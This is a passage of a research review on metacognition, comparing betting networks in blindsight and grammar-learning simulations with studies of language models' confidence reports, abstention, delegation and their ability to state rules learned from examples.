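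### How closely the bets matched people's

To simulate blindsight, Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and then tested them on the same patterns, either intact or with added noise. They added noise instead of cutting the links between the task and betting networks because cutting the links would obviously separate betting from performance. For the grammar task, they trained one set of 15 task networks briefly (the "implicit" condition) and another set for longer (the "explicit" condition).

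The table compares the networks with the human data that Pasquali and colleagues reproduce. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that received a high bet. The figures for GY, the man with blindsight, concern locating a stimulus and differ from those Koch reported.

| Condition | Bettor | Answers right | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
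| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blindsight, faint stimuli | GY | 74% | 16% | 23% |
| | Networks | 78.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | GY | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| | Networks | 80% | 63% | 22.5% |
| Grammar, implicit | People | 80.5% | 45% | 33% |
| | Networks | 72% | 51% | 30% |
| Grammar, explicit | People | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| | Networks | 98% | 65% | 25% |

Pasquali and colleagues call the fit good, based on the share of all bets that were good. For the blindsight networks, this share was 48.5% with faint stimuli and 66% with clear ones. GY's figures were 32% and 80%, so the networks' share was at least higher with clear stimuli, as GY's was.

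The last two columns show that GY bet high on faint stimuli slightly more often when he was wrong, so his bets carried no useful information. The networks bet high four times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. Their type 2 d′ is about 0.99 for faint stimuli and 1.09 for clear ones. Noise made the networks more reluctant to bet high but hardly affected their ability to tell their good answers from their bad ones. The simulation therefore reproduces GY's caution but not his apparent lack of judgement knowledge, the finding that made his case of blindsight interesting.

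The match is better for the implicit grammar condition, where both people and networks bet high somewhat more often after right answers. The explicit condition is harder to compare because Persaud's team matched the two groups' accuracy, but Pasquali and colleagues did not. Their long-trained networks got 98% right, so the 25% in the last column is based on very few errors. These networks also bet low on about a third of their right answers, although always betting high would have been correct 98% of the time. The pre-training may be responsible, because it taught the betting network to bet low on any mismatch between input and output, and the task network correctly rejects an ungrammatical string by producing a mismatch.

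The gambling task needed another design, because a player learns whether a card wins only after choosing it. The task network picked one of four decks and learned from the outcome. The betting network took the task network's hidden units as input, as in 2007, and learned to bet high on cards that won. In the condition Pasquali and colleagues call "low consciousness", they made the betting network learn slowly, and its bets improved later than the deck choices, as they did for Persaud's players. When they let it learn fast, its bets improved along with the deck choices, as they did for players who had answered questions about their strategy. Slow learning could explain the human delay, but the experimenters caused the networks' delay by choosing the learning rate. Pasquali and colleagues also concede that people could learn to bet well in this task without awareness, because every card shows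 them whether their last bet was good.

### MAPS

Vargas, Kastel and colleagues (2025) returned to two of these tasks, blindsight and the artificial grammar, with newer training methods. In *MAPS*, a paper from a workshop on AI and theory of mind, they paired a task network with a betting network and tested the pair on both tasks and several video games. Pasquali and Cleeremans are among the co-authors.

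The grammar task used strings of 3 to 8 letters. The networks were pre-trained on random strings, trained on strings from one grammar (A), and tested on a mixture of strings from A and a second grammar (B). Training lasted 3 epochs in the implicit condition and 12 in the explicit condition. The networks also used a "cascade", in which activity builds up in the units over 50 small steps instead of arriving all at once.

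The reported results are for 3 epochs, averaged over 450 runs. The task network alone scored 54%, against a reported chance level of 15%. Adding the betting network raised this to 57%, adding only the cascade raised it to 61%, and using both gave 62%. With so many runs, even the 3-point gain is statistically reliable, but most of the improvement came from the cascade, and the betting network added only one point to that. In the blindsight task, accuracy was 95% without either addition and 97% with both.

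These scores measure how well the system did the task. Vargas and colleagues report no figures for the bets and no results for the 12-epoch condition, so their paper does not show whether the bets separated right answers from wrong ones, or whether longer training improved the bets. A betting network could help the task network learn and still judge its answers poorly.

### Self-knowledge or one more classifier

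The Brussels group distinguishes sensitivity from awareness in *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012). A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and a Venus flytrap to movement, but neither knows that it is sensitive. On the group's view, a system becomes aware by learning, automatically and unconsciously, to redescribe its own states to itself. A betting network does this in a minimal way, but the group does not think this makes it conscious, and Pasquali and colleagues state that none of their networks is conscious.

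An obvious objection is that the betting network is just another classifier. It learns to predict a label ("right" or "wrong") just as the task network learns to predict digits. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) describes how, where a signal about reliability is available, a network can learn to estimate the probability of being correct "by standard supervised learning". Cleeremans and colleagues raised a version of the objection in 2007, asking why representations of representations should be special when they "are representations also". They replied that these representations inform the system about its own internal states. They added two conditions that no artificial system of the time met: the system must have learned about its states by itself, and it must care what happens to it.

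Cleeremans (2011) later argued even more sharply against relying on reports that a system is designed to make. He writes that it would be easy to program a thermostat to announce the temperature and its own decisions, but the announcing would be "a mere additional process tacked on" to the switching. The same objection applies to his own betting networks, because the experimenters decided that there would be bets, built the part that places them and supplied the correct answers.

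An experiment in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) shows most clearly how much of the result the wiring determines in advance. Phua built agents that move around a small grid, report which of two cues they saw and state a confidence between 0 and 1. A module called the self-model receives the agent's internal state and intended action and feeds the confidence output, which is trained to predict whether the agent's answer is correct. With the module working, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 92% of the time. When Phua replaced the module's output with zeros, this fell to 50%, which is chance, while accuracy on the task barely changed (88.5% before and 88.2% after).

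Phua compares this to blindsight, but the confidence output had no other source of information, so without the module it could only give the same number, about 0.54, for every answer. Pasquali and colleagues had avoided cutting the links in their networks for this reason. Phua's experiment does show that the agent's confidence carried information about its answers, and that the agent could do the task without it.

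Of these simulations, the grammar task best answers the objection. A classifier that had only memorised which strings deserve high bets would be useless on new ones, whereas Pasquali's betting network was trained only on random patterns and still placed somewhat informative bets on grammar strings. It had learned a general sign of reliability, the difference between the task network's input and its output. But anyone with access to both could compute that difference without looking inside the network. The gambling network does read internal states, but Pasquali and colleagues regard its bets as weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because it learned to bet on the same task, and from the same feedback, as it learned to choose.

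Good bets from the betting network show that information about the reliability of the system's answers is present and that a small added network can learn to use it. At most, this gives the system as a whole some judgement knowledge. The betting network finished training before the first grammar string appeared, so it contains nothing about which letters may follow which. Any knowledge of the grammar stays in the task network's weights, and placing a bet does not let the system state a rule or apply it to anything else.

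The labels "implicit" and "explicit" in the grammar simulations also assume that implicit knowledge becomes explicit when it is strong enough. Persaud's team had told people the rules. Nobody can explain a rule to a small autoassociator, so Pasquali and colleagues trained it for longer instead, and Vargas and colleagues did the same, using 3 epochs for implicit knowledge and 12 for explicit. But more practice need not make knowledge more explicit. Cleeremans and colleagues describe a late stage of skill learning, automaticity, in which people no longer need their knowledge about what they know. Extra training also makes a network more accurate, which alone can make its bets look better. An experimenter could separate the two effects by degrading the test strings until the long-trained networks are no more accurate than the others, and then checking whether they still bet better.

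## Bets and confidence reports from language models

In the Brussels simulations, the experimenters had to build a second network to place bets for the first. Researchers can ask a language model how sure it is, or tell it to place a bet, without adding another network. Most research of this kind uses questions about facts, maths and science, so it provides only indirect evidence about learned patterns, but it does show what affects a model's confidence.

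### Three ways to measure confidence

When a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question with "B", researchers can treat the probability it gave to "B" as its confidence. They can also use the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the four options. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain", usually in a new prompt that contains the question and the answer. They can also give it a choice with something at stake, such as how much to bet, or whether to decline the question or pass it to someone else.

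These measures can disagree because each depends on something besides how sound the answer is. A token probability reflects how strongly the model favoured one option, and a model can strongly favour a wrong one. Token probabilities are also less useful for free-text answers, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. Reasoning models write out their working first and have often settled on an option before they reach the final letter, so that letter's probability may be close to 100% even if the working expressed a lot of doubt.

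A model's stated confidence is text it generates, and it may be little more than a habit. In one set of tests by Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Google's Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of questions but got fewer than half of them right. Whether a model takes a bet depends on what it stands to lose and on how readily it bets in general.

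Confidence can also be badly calibrated, meaning that the percentages don't match how often the answers are right, and still separate right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who is 100% sure of every right answer and 99% sure of every wrong one. Their calibration is poor, but their confidence separates the two perfectly. A test of judgement knowledge needs to measure this separation. Many researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right and 1 if the separation is perfect.

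### Bets on other models' answers

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) set up a fictional prediction market in which language models bet on other models' answers. Six models first answered 100 maths and logic questions. Three other models (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then read each question and a short description of each of the six, and predicted whether each had answered correctly. They started with a million imaginary coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction, at even odds. After each round of 25 questions, they learned which predictions had been right.

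| Stake (coins) | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The size of the models' bets was clearly informative about which predictions were sound. Unlike Persaud's volunteers, the models couldn't bet the maximum on every prediction, because their bets in a round couldn't total more than the coins they had.

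Part of the pattern may come from the order of the rounds. A model had enough coins to bet an average of about 6,700 per prediction in the first round and, with its winnings, about 29,000 in the last. Its accuracy also rose from 75% to 87% as it learned how good each of the six models was. Large bets therefore probably came mostly from later rounds, when any bet was more likely to succeed. This can't account for the 98.8%, but it could explain some of the difference between the smaller stakes. Also, 150 of the 871 smallest bets came from a single round in which Qwen bet one coin on every prediction.

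The bettors also didn't need much insight into individual questions. Four of the six models got at least 90% of the answers right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, compared with an average of 81.5% for the bettors.

Todasco also ran the task without bets. Accuracy was 79.1%, and the difference from the runs with bets could be due to chance. The models answered only yes or no in the runs without bets, so we can't tell whether bets reveal more than ordinary confidence ratings would. Dienes and Seth found no sizeable advantage for bets over confidence ratings in people.

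### Passing a question on or declining it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, in which a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The aim is for the two of them to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes a record of how the teammate did on earlier questions. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it handed over the ones it tended to get wrong.

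A model might do this by passing on questions that look hard. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's topic, length, proportion of symbols and digits, and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For some models, he also had the model estimate how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated how well a model's earlier success predicted its decisions after accounting for these cues, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many models scored above 0, but the highest score for any model on any set of questions was 0.3.

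Earlier success is a crude indicator of confidence, since a model can guess right or be sure and wrong. Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, where he had the token probabilities. The best model now reached nearly 0.5. This suggests that models have some internal signal of uncertainty and partly use it.

They often relied on superficial features of the question instead. For nearly 30% of the question features that predicted a model's decisions, those decisions were the opposite of what its accuracy justified. Several models, for example, tended to pass factual questions with numerical answers to their teammate, although they did better than average on them. OpenAI's models were reluctant to pass on any questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage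 points on two sets of questions. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and the newest in the experiment date from August 2025, so current models may well do better still.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied what happens when a model can decline to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and had to choose one of four options. In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in the answer on a ten-step scale. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. (All of them had one.)

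GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right. It got 64% right when it had to answer every question, so declining more than half of them improved its accuracy only modestly. Its decisions followed its earlier token probabilities, which the researchers had rescaled to match its accuracy. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o was just declining hard questions. They measured difficulty by having it answer each question 20 times with the options in a different order, and they also accounted for the subject matter and how easily relevant information could be looked up. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on whether GPT-4o declined as any of these factors.

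Stated and probability-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, but in all four models each helped predict when the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the other. The stated ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the models' decisions partly followed the less reliable signal.

To test whether confidence causes these decisions, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3's activations while it was answering. They calculated the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining and on questions where it only slightly preferred answering, then added or subtracted that difference. Depending on the direction, Gemma declined between 7% and 66.5% of questions, so the difference affects whether it answers. But because the researchers derived the difference from Gemma's preference for answering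 over declining, it may represent that preference as much as confidence in a particular answer.

The models did not treat their confidence as a literal probability either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. A researcher who took declining as a sign of guessing would have been wrong in many of those cases.

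### What stated confidence follows

Stated confidence predicted the models' decisions better than its accuracy would suggest, so it may partly measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran tested this in the later study that included Gemma 4. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictional user or reply "I don't know".

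Kumaran calculated two AUROC scores for each confidence measure, one for predicting whether the model's answer was correct and one for predicting whether the model would stand by that answer. Across eight models and four question sets, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than for predicting correctness. Token probabilities scored about the same for both.

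This gap alone proves little, because a model that stood by every answer with a confidence above 70% would have confidence that predicted its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If token probabilities captured nearly all the information the model had about its correctness, the remainder should show whether stated confidence contains something else. In the four models that did not write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In the reverse calculation, the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

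Kumaran interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit to the answer. But a mistaken impression of the question would produce the same result if it affected both the rating and the later decision, so there need not be a separate signal for commitment. Under either explanation, part of a model's reported confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right. This counts against the earlier abstention study's suggestion that the extra information in stated confidence might come from an ability to detect errors. The control is weaker for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poor guide to correctness, but the 0.16 gap was about as large for them.

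A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. It was identical in both conditions, though the wording around it changed slightly to fit.

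The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when the models gave a percentage, and 26.8 when they chose a phrase. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including ones it would not have chosen, so the bias depends on where the answer appears in the conversation and not on whether the model produced it.

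If the bias raised confidence by the same amount for every answer, it would not change the separation between right and wrong answers. It would still distort the guessing criterion, because a model that overrates answers attributed to it will call few of them guesses. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration in nearly every test, and anyone collecting confidence ratings can easily do the same.

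### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones without knowing anything specific about itself, because it may only need to recognise which questions are hard for language models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for knowledge beyond this. They asked 20 models whether they could solve each of several hundred to a thousand problems in six areas, including general knowledge, law, maths and programming, and compared the models in pairs.

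If Claude and Gemini have insight into their own abilities, Claude should do better on problems that only Claude reports it can solve, and Gemini should do better on problems that only Gemini reports it can solve. Moran and Whiting tested this with a rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for one set of maths problems.

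Even these small figures may not reflect insight. A weak model that said it couldn't solve anything would look well informed next to a strong one, even if it knew nothing about particular problems. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared for every set of problems except one in maths. That exception came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked through it and based their reply on the result.

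For seven combinations of model and problem set, Moran and Whiting also asked the model the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. In six of the seven, the average opinion of all the models predicted the model's success better than its confidence did. On general knowledge, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the group. The replies contained information that the models' verdicts did not reflect. On three of the six sets of problems, a simple program that counted features of the model's reasoning, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's verdict.

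Moran and Whiting set a higher bar than judgement knowledge requires, since a model that recognises hard questions can still have sound confidence in its answers. They also asked for only a yes or no, before the model had answered, so they could easily miss a faint signal. Ackerman removed measurable signs of difficulty instead of comparing models, and did find that some signal remained. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report similarly split results and note that researchers don't agree on what would count as metacognition in a language model.

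Training can greatly improve a model's estimates of its own accuracy, but what it learns depends on the questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a small probe that reads its activations, to predict the probability that the original model would give to the correct option. On topics that were not in the training questions, the correlation rose to 0.73. Some of the increase may come from replacing stated percentages with a probe, which could not be used before it was trained.

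The fine-tuned copies could no longer answer questions, so they only judged another model's answers, like the betting networks of the previous section.

Yax and colleagues then looked at whether the trained estimates followed the original model's accuracy or its consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured one option, right or wrong. The two differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer. The estimates followed accuracy for questions close to the training material and consistency for more distant ones. On new medical topics, one model's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were much too high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong.

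The researchers compare using consistency to first-person knowledge, because it draws on the model's own state and works on any topic. They compare using accuracy to third-person knowledge, since an outside observer could also learn from examples which topics a model is good at. A model that has learned a pattern can also be consistently wrong. If it picks up the wrong regularity from a set of examples and applies it every time, its answers will be consistent and its confidence high, but it will be wrong wherever that regularity and the real rule give different answers.

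### Meta-d′ for language models

Most of these studies report a score that also rises with accuracy on the task, a problem that meta-d′ was designed to solve. Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it, and they rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. Each model made 10,000 to 20,000 judgements on each task.

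The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, against an ideal of 1, so the models' ratings reflected much of the available information but not all of it. AUROC, however, had a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary accuracy across models and tasks. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC because it was worse at its task.

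Of these tasks, spotting a missing "the" is the closest to a test of a learned pattern. Models pick up the use of articles from their training text, much as native speakers do without studying the rule. GPT-5's confidence ratio on this task was in the same range as on the others, which is evidence of judgement knowledge. But it does not show where the confidence came from, since some sentences are plainly easier than others and a model could rate them accordingly. The models may also know the rule from grammar books, so the task can't show whether they learned it from examples or by being told.

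### A betting test for a newly learned pattern

None of the studies covered here has a language model bet on its judgements about a pattern it has just learned. Servajean and Servajean describe the closest test, the Eleusis Benchmark, which David Louapre adapted from a card game. A model plays cards one at a time, learns whether each fits a hidden rule, and decides when to commit to a guess. It loses points for waiting and for wrong guesses. Louapre found that some models play recklessly and others cautiously. But a model has to find the rule to win, so the game can't show whether a model that can't state a rule can still tell which of its judgements are sound.

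An experiment to test this could use a new grammar for every run, built from made-up words so that the model's training text couldn't help. The model would either see a few dozen grammatical strings in its prompt or learn them through fine-tuning. It would then see pairs of new strings, one grammatical and one not, and choose the grammatical one. This forced choice prevents the strictness that Ma and Xu suspected in gpt-4o, since the model can't reject both strings. The two strings should be equally long, and in many pairs both should contain only pairs of adjacent words that occurred in the examples. Otherwise the model could choose well by spotting unfamiliar fragments, and bet well by noticing how unfamiliar they looked.

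After each choice, the model would bet low or high. It would not be told whether its answer was right, because Todasco's bettors improved a great deal with feedback. The experimenter would vary the payoffs so that a high bet wins one extra coin if the answer is right and loses one, three or nine extra coins if it is wrong. A high bet is then worth placing when the chance of being right is above 50%, 75% or 90%, respectively. As the losses grow, a model that can judge its answers should bet high less often, and the answers it bets high on should be right more often. A model that is cautious but cannot judge its answers would also bet high less often, but the answers it bet high on would be right no more often than the rest. In a further condition, the model would choose between betting on its answer and a random draw with no possible loss, as in the experiments with sweets.

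A second model would see the same examples and pairs of strings, along with the first model's choices, and bet on whether those choices are right. It should be about as good at the task as the first model, because Moran and Whiting found that differences in accuracy can look like self-knowledge. If the second model's bets separate right answers from wrong ones just as well, the first model's bets give no evidence of special access to its own workings. They could still reflect judgement knowledge, since both models may know the grammar well enough to spot mistakes. If the first model learned the grammar through fine-tuning, the experimenter could also collect bets from a copy without the fine-tuning. Those bets would show how well a model can do by judging which strings look difficult, without knowing the grammar. To measure the ownership bias, the experimenter should present every choice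 to both models as their own in some runs and as someone else's in others.

A reasoning model could also work out the rules while deciding how much to bet, so the experimenter would need to turn reasoning off or read the reasoning to check for this.

Finally, some runs should include the rules in the prompt, much as Persaud's team told some of its volunteers the rules, and use harder pairs of strings to keep accuracy the same. If a model bets no better with the rules in the prompt, its bets are probably a poor measure of what it knows, and uninformative bets in the other runs would not show that its knowledge of the grammar was implicit.

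## Asking a model to state a rule it picked up from examples in the prompt

A researcher can test whether a model knows the rule behind its answers, since even a well-placed bet doesn't show this. The researcher shows the model some examples, checks that it handles new cases correctly, and then asks what the rule is. Ma and Xu did this with gpt-4o and o3-mini in three experiments, one of which used the invented language described at the start of this report.

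### Plural endings, word pairs and letter strings

In another experiment, adapted from work by Kathryn Schuler and colleagues, the models read 13 short English paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Five of the nouns in one version, and three in the other, formed their plural with "-ka" (one mawg, six mawgka). Each of the others had its own ending. The models then filled in the plurals of six new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked them how they had chosen the endings and what patterns they had noticed.

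| | Five regular nouns: used "-ka" | Named "-ka" as regular | Three regular nouns: used "-ka" | Named "-ka" as regular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human adults | 65% | not reported | 52% | not reported |
| o3-mini | 76% | 10 of 15 runs | 57% | 7 of 15 runs |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 0 of 15 runs | 5% | 0 of 15 runs |

The regular nouns were also the most common, so "-ka" appeared on 76% of the plurals in the first version's examples and 59% in the second's. o3-mini used "-ka" at almost exactly these rates, and in more than half of its runs it identified "-ka" as the regular ending. gpt-4o reported that there was a regular pattern in six runs of the first version and two of the second, but it never identified the ending correctly. In some runs it listed both "-ka" and "-po".

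gpt-4o's behaviour with five regular nouns looks like implicit sensitivity. It used "-ka" about twice as often as a random choice among the five endings would have, yet it could not say that "-ka" was special. With three regular nouns, it used "-ka" less often than a random choice would have, so it had no tendency to report. A failed self-report says something about explicit knowledge only if the model has learned the pattern in the first place.

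In the experiment with paired words, Ma and Xu also asked the models to correct wrong sentences. gpt-4o could fix the word order and replace a word of the wrong kind, but it could not fix sentences in which a marker had the wrong partner. o3-mini fixed nearly everything by finding similar sentences among the 24 examples, although in many runs it reported that it had no general rule. A model can therefore pass a correction test without a rule if it can still consult the examples.

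Ma and Xu took the remaining experiment, which used letter strings, from *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020). Alamia and colleagues had taught each of 56 people one of four artificial grammars. Each person sorted 480 strings into right and wrong and was told after every answer whether it was correct. Two of the grammars, A and B, were finite-state grammars like Reber's. In the other two, the letters came in pairs and the second half of a string depended on the first. If P is paired with T and N with H, then PPN is followed by HTT in the grammar that reverses the order and by TTH in the grammar that keeps it.

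People became more accurate with all four grammars. When the researchers asked them to describe the rules, none of the 30 people who had learned A or B could report any part of them. Three of the 15 people who had learned the reversing grammar stated its rule, as did three of the 11 who had learned the remaining grammar. Those six could also point to the wrong letter in seven new strings, and the others could not. All the participants then sorted more strings with a printed diagram of the rules, and did better than before.

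For A and B, Alamia and colleagues also asked seven multiple-choice questions about details of the grammar. The questions for B appear in an earlier version of their paper, *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019). They cover, for example, which letters are likely to come first, which cannot appear twice in a row and which tend to follow X. People rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those who had learned A, the simpler grammar, chose more of the right letters than those who had learned B. The questions therefore detected partial knowledge that the open request had missed, as Perruchet and Pacteau's ratings of letter pairs did. But people were no more confident about A than about B, so they seem not to have noticed that they knew more about A.

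Ma and Xu showed the models 120 strings from A or B, one at a time and with feedback, and then asked the same seven questions without the answer options. Both models' sorting improved with practice, and both sorted strings and answered questions better for A than for B. Alamia and colleagues wrote the questionnaire to measure explicit knowledge, but Ma and Xu call it a test of implicit knowledge. The original label fits better, since answering "which letters tend to follow X?" requires stating part of the pattern. However, people had to answer from memory, while the models still had all 120 strings and their correct labels in the conversation and could have worked out the answers by rereading.

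The 15 runs of the plural task used only three random orders of the paragraphs, each repeated five times. Ma and Xu also set gpt-4o to choose its most probable word every time, so its repeated runs should be nearly identical. The difference between 10 and 7 runs out of 15 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between o3-mini's 17 correct reports and gpt-4o's none is less likely to be due to chance, but it concerns one simple pattern and two models that are now old. The experiments do establish that a model's ability to describe a pattern can differ from its ability to follow it, as happens in people.

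### Simple sorting rules, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

An earlier test used much simpler patterns. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced ArticulateRules, a dataset built from 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "does not start with the word 'pig'". The models saw five-word strings, each labelled true or false, and had to label a new one. In a separate prompt with the same kind of examples, they had to state the rule.

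Before asking a model for a rule, Sherburn and colleagues tried to make sure that it was following the rule. If every example containing "dog" is in lower case, a model may or may not have learned that capitals matter, so they also tested strings with capitalised words, misspellings, synonyms and translations. Even a perfect score on these doesn't prove that the model is using the rule "contains 'lizard'", because it could be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears.

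They then looked at the three rules that each model followed best. The table shows how often each model was right on average.

| Model | Labels for ordinary strings | Labels for altered strings | Choosing between two descriptions | Stating the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 followed its rules nearly as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state them. Part of the difference may come from GPT-4's training to follow instructions. The version of GPT-3 in this test had only learned to continue text, so it may have failed to state some rules it knew because it didn't understand what the question asked for.

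Sherburn and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3 to state the rules it followed. They fine-tuned it until it reliably followed ten of the rules, even on altered strings, then asked it to state them with labelled examples still in the prompt. All of its descriptions were wrong. They then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never correctly stated seven of the ten rules, and it scored above 15% on only one.

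Before the training on explanations, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did worse than chance at choosing between two descriptions of some rules. It chose the correct description 17% of the time for "does not contain the word" and 8% for "does not start with the word". Guessing would have given 50%, so something must have drawn it towards the wrong description. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that a model may choose whichever description looks more like the examples, which would hurt it most on rules about a word being absent.

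### Newer models and harder rules

These results date from 2023, and newer models can state much harder rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids show a transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, one number per colour, and had to give both the rule and the finished grid. People had done the same puzzles, but saw the grids as pictures.

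o3 completed 76% of the grids correctly, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on a pattern the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people, though the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the human rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

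A model that accurately states an unintended rule knows the pattern it is using. Beger and colleagues found that the grid a model produced matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, whether or not the grid was correct. Their study was about abstract reasoning, and the models' failure to find the intended pattern is a weakness in that ability, not in self-report.

The models also failed in the opposite way, stating rules that they could not carry out. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. This happened partly because the models misread the size of the grids. A model that does poorly on new items may therefore still have found the pattern.

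Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, in which models play a text adventure. In one version, the player must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour, so a ranger who is also a berserker can be beaten only with a colossal grey weapon. The model has to work out the rule from accounts of earlier fights. Zheng and colleagues made sure these accounts contained enough information to identify the rule, which removes one common reason for a learner to settle on a different one.

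They scored the models in two ways. A judge model rated each stated rule as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). The other score was the success rate multiplied by a measure of efficiency:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try every option, and t is the number the model took. With nine options, a model scores 1 if it succeeds on its first attempt, 0.25 if it needs three attempts, and 0 if it needs all nine.

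The experiment tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Seven people, who tried one version of each task, beat the strongest model by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule. The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 across models and tasks, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models, especially Gemini, did reasonably well on tasks whose rules they could barely describe.

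This could be implicit sensitivity, but Zheng and colleagues found a simpler explanation for some of it. When they varied how much of the evidence the models saw, success on one task peaked before the evidence was complete, then declined. Success followed the chance of getting the answer by copying a weapon from one of the accounts, not how much the accounts revealed about the rule, and a model that copies has no rule to report. People who scored badly on stating the rule were usually inefficient too, so copying seems to have helped the models more than it helped people.

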